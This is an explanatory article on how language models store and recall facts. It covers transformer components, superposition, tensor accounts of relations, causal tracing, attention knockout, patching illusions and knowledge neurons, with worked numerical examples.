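# How Language Models Represent Facts: Neurons, Directions and Tensors

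## Facts, neurons, directions and tensors defined

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given the words "The capital of France is", a trained model puts most of its probability on "Paris". Training adjusted billions of numerical weights until the model predicted its training text well, so something in those weights must link France to Paris, even though no one entered that fact as a record.

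Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computation a trained network carries out, and its researchers often use facts as a test case. *Tensors and Factual Recall in Language Models* (Wong, 2025) points out that a factual question usually has one right answer, and that large databases of facts already exist to test a model against. Researchers disagree about the form a stored fact takes. Some look for it in a handful of units, some in overlapping directions, some in one linear function per relation, and some in a single three-way array of numbers.

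### A fact as a triple

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The prompt supplies two parts and the model must produce the third. The wording determines which entity is the subject. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) turn "Paris is the capital city of France" into a triple with Paris as the subject and France as the object.

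The relation is easy to overlook because people fill it in without noticing. In another blog post, *Tensor associated to a database* (2025), Wong gives the example "Michael Jordan, basketball", which sounds like a fact only because the reader assumes a relation such as "played". If the relation is "played in 1994", the right answer is baseball, and a mechanism that only tied Jordan to basketball would give the wrong answer.

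### How a transformer completes the sentence

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In GPT-J, one of the open models that Christ and colleagues study, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position instead of replacing it, so the vector at any depth is the token's original vector plus everything that the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

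Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the output of one head at position i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ M

where xⱼ is the stream vector at position j (i itself or an earlier one), M is a fixed matrix learned in training, and the aᵢⱼ are positive weights that sum to one. The head computes these weights afresh for every prompt. At the word "is", a head might give a high weight to "France" and so copy across part of what the stream holds there.

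The other block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block), works on each position by itself. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it, leaving out constant terms, as

MLP(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Here x is the stream vector, K and V are learned matrices with the same number of rows, and f is a simple nonlinear function. f is often ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Models also rescale the vector before each block, and most analyses absorb this step into the neighbouring weights.

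After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream vector at the final position by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit of "Paris" is also a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that every attention head and every MLP block contributes a term, so it makes sense to ask how much a single component adds to the right answer's logit.

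Attention and MLP blocks seem to have different roles in recalling a fact. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the sequence that earlier studies found. First, attention in early layers combines information from the tokens of the subject's name at the last of those tokens. MLP blocks at that token then add the subject's attributes to the residual stream. Finally, attention at the end of the prompt extracts the attribute that fits the relation.

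### Neurons and privileged bases

Written out row by row, the MLP formula becomes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

and each term in the sum is one MLP neuron. It has a detecting vector kᵢ, which is a row of K, and a writing vector vᵢ, which is the matching row of V. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions and x were (2, 1). A neuron with detecting vector (1, −1) and writing vector (0, 3) computes x·k = 2 − 1 = 1. ReLU leaves the 1 as it is, so the neuron adds (0, 3) and the stream becomes (2, 4). Had x been (1, 2), the product would have been −1, ReLU would have returned zero, and the neuron would have added nothing.

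Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) use "neuron" in this sense in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, while Ferrando and colleagues use it only for the activation, the number f(x·kᵢ). The detecting vectors seem to respond to patterns that people can recognize. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, collected the text fragments that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every neuron. One neuron responded to passages about television shows.

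Many recent models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, use gated MLPs, in which every neuron has two detecting vectors instead of one. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, the model takes the dot product of x with each detecting vector, passes one result through a ReLU-like curve, and multiplies the output by the other result. Because this other result can be negative, the same neuron may add its writing vector in one context and subtract it in another.

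Neurons differ mathematically from other directions in the MLP's hidden layer because the function f acts on each hidden unit separately, which ties the computation to those particular axes. For example, ReLU turns the hidden vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A set of axes that the computation treats specially in this way is called a privileged basis. It makes training more likely to line up meaningful properties with single neurons, but does not guarantee it.

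The residual stream has no privileged basis. Every block reads from it and writes to it through a matrix, so rotating everything written to the stream and reversing that rotation in the matrices that read from it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no more reason to expect the stream's 17th coordinate to mean something than any other direction.

One exception is that some stream coordinates in trained models take extreme values, up to 20 times larger than the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. After they swapped in a rescaling step that treats all axes alike, randomly rotating the stream barely changed how well the model predicted text. They tentatively attribute the extreme values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the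 update to each weight separately. If they are right, the extreme values are a by-product of training that the model does not need.

### Directions and superposition

When an activation space has no special axes, researchers look for properties along directions. A direction is a vector v in that space, and Gerstner and Schütze count it as present in an activation x when x·v is well above zero. In the best-known example, from word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. When several properties are active at once, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its property. A neuron's activation is also a value along a direction, in this case an axis of the hidden layer.

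A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent three properties if their directions overlap. This is called superposition. For example, three arrows of length one, drawn 120 degrees apart from the same point, can represent properties A, B and C. The dot product of any two arrows is −½. If only A is active, the readings along A, B and C are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. If A and B are active together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so ReLU leaves the right pair at half strength. If all three are active, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works as long as few properties are active at once.

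In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that networks can learn to store properties as overlapping directions through training alone. They trained small ReLU networks to represent five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were often active together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was rarely active, it stored more of them as overlapping directions. They wrote that it is "very unclear" how far this carries over to real networks. Still, there is clearly pressure on space in a transformer's residual stream. One MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream.

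Superposition would also explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. The toy-model study calls any such property a feature. The word now often refers more narrowly to a direction that a sparse autoencoder has learned from data, and this is the meaning that matters for facts. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions.

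### Triples as matrices and tensors

Eight facts about three people and two countries are enough to explain the remaining terms. They come from *Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025), a study of how much a single attention layer can memorise.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | born in | Singapore |
| Astrid | lives in | Malaysia |
| Bernard | born in | Singapore |
| Bernard | lives in | Singapore |
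| Colin | born in | Malaysia |
| Colin | lives in | Malaysia |
| Singapore | currency | dollar |
| Malaysia | currency | ringgit |

Any one relation fits in a matrix, with a 1 where the fact holds and a 0 elsewhere. For "born in" it looks like this:

| | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 1 |
| Bernard | 0 | 1 |
| Colin | 1 | 0 |

The outer product of two vectors is the matrix formed by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. For example, the outer product of (1, 2) and (3, 4) has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). The rows of an outer product are always multiples of a single row. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. The "born in" matrix has rank 2. It is the sum of the outer product of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives the rows for Astrid and Bernard, and the outer product of (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0), which gives Colin's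 row. One outer product is not enough because Colin's row is not a multiple of Astrid's.

A tensor is an array with any number of indices; a matrix is a tensor with two. To hold all eight triples, Wong pads the three relation matrices with zeros until each has five rows (one per subject) and four columns (one per object), then stacks them into a tensor with 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 entries, eight of which equal 1.

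The outer product extends to three vectors. Its entry at position (i, j, k) is the product of the first vector's i-th number, the second's j-th and the third's k-th. Roughgarden and Valiant (2024) use the vectors (1, 2, 3), (−1, 1) and (10, 20) as an example in their lecture notes *Tensors, and Low-Rank Tensor Recovery*. The result is a stack of two matrices. The first has rows (−10, 10), (−20, 20) and (−30, 30), and the second is twice the first.

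Tensor rank is the smallest number of these three-way outer products that sum to a given tensor. For example, a stack of two 2 × 2 matrices has tensor rank 2 if the first has a 1 in its top left corner, the second has a 1 in its bottom right corner, and all other entries are 0. Two outer products are enough because each can produce one of the 1s. A single outer product cannot produce both, because its matrices would all be multiples of the same matrix.

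A single outer product can also cover more than one fact. Bernard was born in Singapore and lives there, so the outer product of a vector marking Bernard, a vector marking both "born in" and "lives in", and a vector marking Singapore gives two of the eight triples. Wong gets a tensor rank below eight for this small database because of such overlaps.

Tensors differ from matrices in two ways that matter for interpretability. Computers can find a matrix's rank quickly, but finding the rank of a three-way tensor is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every case. Roughgarden and Valiant explain that a three-way tensor has essentially one shortest decomposition whenever the vectors in each of the three positions are linearly independent, and an efficient algorithm can then find it. A matrix of rank 2 or more, by contrast, splits into outer products in infinitely many ways, so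 its factors need not be meaningful.

### Four accounts of the same eight facts

On the neuron account, a few MLP neurons detect Astrid together with "born in" and write a vector that raises the logit of "Singapore". *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) examines this idea and traces the term "knowledge neuron". Yona and colleagues test a variant in which one neuron stands for Astrid and gives access to everything the model has stored about her.

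On the feature account, a model represents Astrid, or the property of being born in Singapore, as a learned direction spread over many neurons. The weights still store associations, but *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes these as associations between directions rather than between neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues for using directions as the unit because neurons too often respond to unrelated facts.

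On the linear-map account, "born in" is a function Ws + b, where s is the subject's vector, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The same function maps Astrid and Bernard to Singapore and Colin to Malaysia. "Lives in" and "currency" each have their own function.

On the tensor account, those three functions are slices of one array, and the relations share components wherever their facts overlap.

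Some of these accounts are compatible. A slice of a tensor is itself a linear map, and a linear map could operate on directions that a sparse autoencoder would find. But the accounts differ in which facts a model should lose when part of it is disabled. If a few neurons held only Astrid's birthplace, switching them off should leave Bernard's intact. If a shared component held both Bernard's birthplace and his home, removing it should make the model lose both facts.

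### Storage, form and use

Arguments over these accounts often confuse three questions: where a fact sits in the weights, what form it takes in the activations, and what the model uses when it answers. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with every prompt, so evidence about one is at best indirect evidence about the other. If a researcher can use a linear map to recover "Singapore" from the vector for Astrid, they have learned something about the fact's form, but not which weights put the information there or whether any later layer reads it.

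Where factual recall happens may differ between models. Most early work placed it in MLP blocks, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs do at the last token of the subject.

Hochman and colleagues tested which layers of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are enough to recall a fact. They let the subject's vector pass through only a chosen subset of layers and filled the skipped layers with activations from a prompt about a different subject. They searched for subsets that still gave the right answer but failed if any one layer was removed. For most facts, such a subset had more than one layer, often with gaps in between. Most facts also had at least one alternative subset, deeper and longer than the one the model normally relies on. Showing that some layers are enough to produce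 "German" as Angela Merkel's mother tongue therefore does not show that the model normally gets the answer from them.

The same result may explain a puzzle in research on model editing, which changes a model's weights to alter a fact. Edits often work best at different layers from the ones where other methods locate the fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes a step the computation has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there.

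## What activation and intervention experiments can show

Researchers study how a model recalls a fact by reading its activations, or by changing them and observing the effect on its answer. These experiments can support four claims: the fact can be decoded from an activation, a unit is necessary for recalling it, a unit is sufficient to produce it, and an effect is selective, meaning that other facts stay intact. Each claim needs a different test, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

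### Four claims and their controls

A probe tests whether a fact can be decoded from a hidden state. Suppose a probe trained to read people's native languages gets 70% of a test set right. If 70% of those people are native English speakers, a probe that ignored the hidden state and always answered "English" would do equally well. To control for this, researchers can compare the probe with the majority answer for each relation, using subjects that were not in its training data. A probe that beats the majority answer still shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the usual remedy, in which researchers rank layers or components by how well probes work on them, then intervene to see whether the model needs them.

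Ablation tests whether a model needs particular units to produce an answer. Suppose that switching off 20 neurons lowers the probability of "Paris" from 80% to 50%. Those neurons may have nothing to do with Paris, because switching off any 20 active neurons in that layer might disrupt the model as much. To check this, researchers can use a wrong-unit control, in which they switch off 20 other neurons with similar activity in the same layer and compare the drops. Ablation can also miss a unit that matters. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that normally inactive components can take over when researchers remove another one, so the model may still give the right answer.

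Patching tests whether an activation is sufficient to change a model's answer. If researchers copy an activation from "The Colosseum is in" into a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the model answers "Rome", that activation was enough to change the answer, given everything else in the run. If the model merely stops answering "Paris", the evidence is much weaker, since almost any large disturbance could do that. The random-direction control tests for this by adding a random vector of the same length instead. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which random vectors could shift a model's output more than meaningful vectors of the same length. The paper also uses a stricter control, a change recorded from a different entity, which is a realistic activation with the wrong content.

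To test selectivity, researchers check facts that the intervention should have left alone. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, fine-tuned GPT-J on single false facts. The model then gave the new answer every time, but it also got nearly 90% of prompts about similar subjects wrong. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, measure this kind of damage with a neighbourhood score:

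1 − |p* − p| / (½ + |p − ½|)

Here p is the probability of the false answer for a similar subject before the edit, and p* is the probability afterwards. If the edit changes the country of Paris, the similar subject could be Marseille. The denominator is the largest possible change, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.51 gives a score of ½. The score covers only the edited relation, so it does not measure damage to other facts about Paris.

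### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, the method that Meng and colleagues used to look for facts in GPT models, is a sufficiency test repeated at every token and layer. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the researchers store every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer.
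3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but reset one activation, at one token and one layer, to its clean value.

If P, P\* and Pᵣ are the probabilities of "Seattle" in the three runs, the total effect of the noise is P − P\* and the indirect effect of the restored activation is Pᵣ − P\*. An activation with a large indirect effect carries enough information to restore much of the probability lost to the noise.

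Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, could complete correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring late-layer states at the last token of the prompt brought the answer back, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from that position. More surprisingly, restoring middle-layer states at the last token of the subject also helped. Restoring just the layer 15 state there recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the loss.

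They then restored the outputs of MLP and attention blocks separately. Restoring one block's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. In another experiment, they restored a state in an early layer but held the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring the early state then lost its effect, but it still worked when they held the attention outputs instead. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve the subject's properties and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

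Some cases differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive state was at "Windows" rather than at the last token. The method also needs strong noise. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. With a third of that amount, the answer changed too little for them to measure the effect of restoration.

Later work supports the two sites but raises doubts about the details. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found both in all four models it traced, including models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. MLPs contributed more than attention at the early site, even in Qwen. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that early attention matters more in Qwen models. That study blocked each module's output directly,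 on the grounds that Meng and colleagues' procedure did not suppress attention enough. But the 2026 study also knocked out MLPs and still found the early MLP site, so the difference in method may not explain the conflict.

The exact layer is even less certain, because the layer that tracing identifies can depend on the wording of the prompt as well as the fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced one fact through three wordings and found the peak at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Three prompts are too few to show how common such shifts are.

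### Attention knockout

Causal tracing finds states that can restore an answer, but it does not show which route the information normally takes. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, looked for the route by blocking attention between tokens. Only attention moves information from one token to another, so they could stop the last token from attending to the subject by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weights zero.

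They did this with about 1,200 facts each in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Some information might already have crossed before any single blocked layer, so they blocked windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

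Geva and colleagues also examined what the subject's vector contains when the last token attends to it. They multiplied the vector by the unembedding matrix, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, a build-up they call subject enrichment. Removing the early MLP outputs at the last subject token cut this share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

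The next step is attribute extraction. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention block wrote a vector to the last token whose top-scoring word was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. When attention did this, the answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was selecting it from many candidates. In about 30% of these cases, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights already linked the subject to the answer. Attention may therefore store some associations, whereas causal tracing had pointed mainly to MLPs.

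This two-stage account is still the usual starting point for research on factual recall. The main revision comes from Hochman and colleagues, who found that a single block of enrichment layers is too simple a picture for most facts.

### Why an edit does not locate a fact

If causal tracing showed where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J gave correctly when prompted. They mainly used Meng and colleagues' own editing method, which makes a rank-one change to the weights of one MLP layer. For each layer, they compared the method's success with the tracing effect.

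At layer 6, the method's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%, partly because the edit scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to predict. But tracing was hardly more useful with other editing methods, or when the goal was to erase or strengthen a fact. It added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit closely resembled tracing, by making the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

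A successful edit at some layer is therefore not evidence that the layer stored the original fact, and a peak in causal tracing does not show which layer to edit. Tracing does show that a restored state carries enough information to bring back much of the answer. Hase and colleagues also note that edits work better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens, so tracing may still help in choosing which token to edit, if not which layer.

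### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation for edits that succeed in the wrong layer. It starts from a problem with patching a single direction instead of a whole activation. For a direction v of length one, this kind of patch changes the hidden vector h to

h + ((h′ − h)·v) v

where h′ is the hidden vector from the other run. Everything at right angles to v stays the same.

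Suppose a network turns an input x into three hidden units (x, 0, x) and computes its output as 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals x, and it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit also varies with x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second unit would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

We can also patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two hidden vectors differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the patched direction is (2, 2, 0). The patch therefore turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5. The patch leaves the third unit unchanged and uses the variation in the first unit to activate the second, which is inactive in normal use. Patching either the first or the second unit alone would leave the output at 1. Judged only by its output, the patch may look as though it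 found where the network represents its input.

This effect can easily arise in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 Small, each block has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the hidden space cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues trained directions in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL to change one factual answer into another, such as "Paris" into "Rome". The patches usually worked, but they stopped working when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the output weights map to zero. Patching the whole MLP activation also had little effect. On a different task, choosing between two names, they could find an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

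They also showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a closely related intervention on one direction has nearly the same effect as a rank-one edit. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a pathway the model was not using, even if the edited layer does not store the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and see these effects as ordinary facts about distributed representations. Their strongest objection to the factual experiment is that each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it might only return the other fact's answer. A direction that represents something general, such as a landmark's city, should also work on facts it was not fitted to.

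On the names task, where testing did use new examples, the MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of answers. Wu and colleagues count this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues consider the patch significant because it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, and because a few such components together could flip the answer.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the three-unit example undermines the test for illusions. Part of the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), has no effect on the output. Patching along the part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2), moves the output only from 1 to 1.8. Rescaling that part to length one moves the output to 5, but the same is true for the misleading direction, so with only one output the test cannot distinguish the two.

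The disagreement is partly about what counts as a mechanism. A patch can show what a model can compute, but an account of factual recall has to describe what the model does on an unmodified prompt. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, where earlier layers cannot bypass the patch, and checking which components write to the direction and read from it.

### Measuring how much of an effect carries over

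Recent studies measure how much a restoration changes the model's output, not just whether the answer changes. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) scores each restoration by the gap between the logits of the true answer and a false one. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", it compares "Virginia" with "Milan". A restoration that raised the logits of all place names equally would leave this gap unchanged. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports the fraction of the lost probability that each restoration recovers, because the same corruption harms some models much more than others.

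Chen and colleagues compare the effect of a patch with the effect of changing the prompt itself. In one of their examples, they replace SLIB with JDeveloper, another piece of software. This should favour "Oracle Corporation" over "Java" when the question is about the developer, and "Java" over "Oracle Corporation" when it is about the programming language. They record how the replacement changes the hidden states halfway through the model in questions about one relation, then add that change to the hidden states in a question about the other. If the subject's vector holds many attributes at once, as Geva and colleagues' account implies, much of the effect should carry over.

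It did so only in part. The transferred states reduced the error by 45% in a small Qwen model and 49% in a small Llama model, compared with predicting no change. Chen and colleagues split the effect into a shared part and a relation-selective part. If both questions shift by 2 units towards "Oracle Corporation", the shared effect is 2 and the relation-selective effect is 0. If each shifts by 2 towards its own correct answer, the shared effect is 0 and the relation-selective effect is 2. Most of what carried over was a shift towards the same answer in both questions. In the Llama model, the error on the relation-selective part was 11.4% higher than if no change had been predicted, even though the overall error fell by 49%.

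A later experiment added the same change to both questions. The change contained no relation, and it reduced the selective error more than random changes or changes from other entities did. The receiving question therefore helps select the answer, as the extraction account predicts, even though the transferred state does not reliably reproduce the full effect.

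## Neurons as the store of a single fact

The neuron account of factual recall began as a way of reading the MLP formula, and its best-known version is the knowledge neuron.

### MLP blocks as key-value memories

A key-value memory is a network component that stores pairs of vectors, each consisting of a key and a value. It compares an input with every key, turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values. Geva and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that an MLP block does almost the same thing, with each neuron's detecting vector kᵢ as a key and its writing vector vᵢ as the matching value. The only difference is that the weights f(x·kᵢ) need not sum to one, so many neurons can be strongly active at once.

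If this reading is right, keys should respond to recognizable patterns, and values should promote the tokens that tend to follow those patterns. The evidence for the keys is strong. Graduate students who labelled the sampled neurons found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which covered 65–80% of the fragments they examined. In the lowest nine of the model's 16 layers, most patterns were superficial, such as fragments that all ended in "substitutes". Higher layers had more patterns based on meaning, such as fragments that all ended with a time range.

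The evidence for the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each writing vector by the unembedding and checked whether the top token was the word that followed the neuron's most activating fragment. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. For a few neurons, the top token predicted the next word very well. One neuron's top token was "part", which was the next word in 92% of its 50 most activating fragments.

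These are patterns in text rather than facts, and a single neuron rarely determines the layer's prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any individual neuron. MLP neurons seem to detect patterns and produce predictions, but these results don't show whether a few of them could be responsible for one fact.

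### How researchers find knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for a handful of neurons in BERT that store a single fact. BERT is an older transformer that fills in a blank using the words on both sides, instead of continuing a text. The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. They used 27,738 facts from the ParaRel dataset, covering 34 relations with between eight and nine wordings per relation on average.

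They turned each fact into cloze prompts, which leave a blank for the answer, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They then searched for neurons in three steps:

1. For each prompt, they gave every neuron a score for its contribution to the right answer.
2. They kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score for that prompt.
3. They kept only those that passed for at least about 70% of the fact's wordings. They reasoned that neurons for grammar or particular words would change with the wording, while neurons for the fact would not.

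The score comes from a method called integrated gradients. Let w̄ be the neuron's activation at the blank, and let P(w) be the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is set to w. The score is

Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where P′ is the slope of P. The formula adds up the effect of each small increase as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. Taken literally, it equals P(w̄) − P(0). If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.40 with the neuron at zero and 0.52 with the neuron at its normal activation, the score is 0.12.

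This procedure found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. That number is partly a choice, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the 70% threshold for each relation until the average fell between two and five. How much the facts overlapped is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. Some of the neurons therefore seem to belong to a relation or a type of answer rather than to one fact. (Others might belong to a subject, which is the idea behind the entity cells of Yona and colleagues.)

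Dai and colleagues then changed the neurons' activations. They also tried editing ten facts per relation by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' writing vectors and adding eight times the new answer's embedding.

| Intervention | Measure | Knowledge neurons | Control neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set activations to zero | Change in probability of right answer | −29.03% | −1.47% |
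| Double activations | Change in probability of right answer | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Edit writing vectors | Old answer no longer on top | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| Edit writing vectors | New answer on top | 34.4% | 0.0% |

Dai and colleagues used neurons selected by activation alone as controls for the first two interventions, and random neurons as controls for editing. The percentage changes in probability are relative, so a 29% fall would reduce a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36.

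The neurons also responded to text from outside the dataset. Their average activation was 0.485 on web passages that mentioned both the subject and the object, with the object masked, but only 0.019 on passages that mentioned the subject alone. The neurons for Ireland's capital were much more active when a sentence described Dublin as the capital than when it called the city an iconic destination.

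*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) repeated the basic intervention on newer models, using questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" In LLaMA3-8B, switching off the neurons for both facts turned 91.6% of the correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 3.7% for the same number of random neurons. The contrast was smaller in LLaMA2-7B, at 63.9% and 25.5%. Random neurons are a weaker control than neurons with high activations, because many of them may be nearly inactive anyway.

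### The argument for storage

These results suggest a short argument, which critics call the knowledge neuron thesis:

1. Attribution finds the neurons responsible for a fact.
2. Changing those neurons changes the model's answer.
3. Therefore, those neurons store the fact.

Dai and colleagues are more cautious than this. They call their studies preliminary, present storage as a hypothesis, and usually write that the neurons "express" a fact.

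The evidence for the two premises is not fully independent. If a neuron's score is the probability lost when that neuron is set to zero, then switching off high-scoring neurons will almost inevitably lower the probability. The suppression experiment therefore largely repeats the measurement used to select the neurons. The responses to web text and the edits are better evidence because the selection procedure did not guarantee either result.

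### Neurons that vary with the wording

If attribution finds the neurons responsible for a fact, it should find roughly the same ones however the prompt is worded. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. For each fact, it divided the number of neurons that attribution found for at least two wordings by the number found for at least one. Suppose attribution finds neurons A and B for one wording, B and C for a second, and D and E for a third. Only B appears more than once, so the score is 1/5.

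They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a low cutoff. Three attribution methods all classified 77% of the facts in LLaMA3-8B as inconsistent, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. These shares depend on the cutoff, but the scores themselves are low. With Dai and colleagues' method, even the consistent facts in LLaMA3-8B averaged only 0.16, and the inconsistent ones 0.03.

Dai and colleagues' filter would hide this variation because it discards every neuron that does not recur across wordings. It can find any shared neurons, but the final list does not show how much else the model used.

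Chen and colleagues also tried to erase facts by setting the weights of their neurons to zero. Erasing an inconsistent fact through the neurons for one wording hardly affected the other wordings. In LLaMA3-8B, the effect on other wordings scored 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts. Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score to 0.40, but it also seriously damaged the model, raising its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, by 105%.

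Under query localization, a proposed replacement for the original thesis, knowledge neurons are tied to a particular wording of a query, and attention helps select which ones become active. In a supporting experiment, reducing the largest attention scores for a query lowered the activations of that query's own knowledge neurons, while those of random neurons and of the neurons for other wordings changed little.

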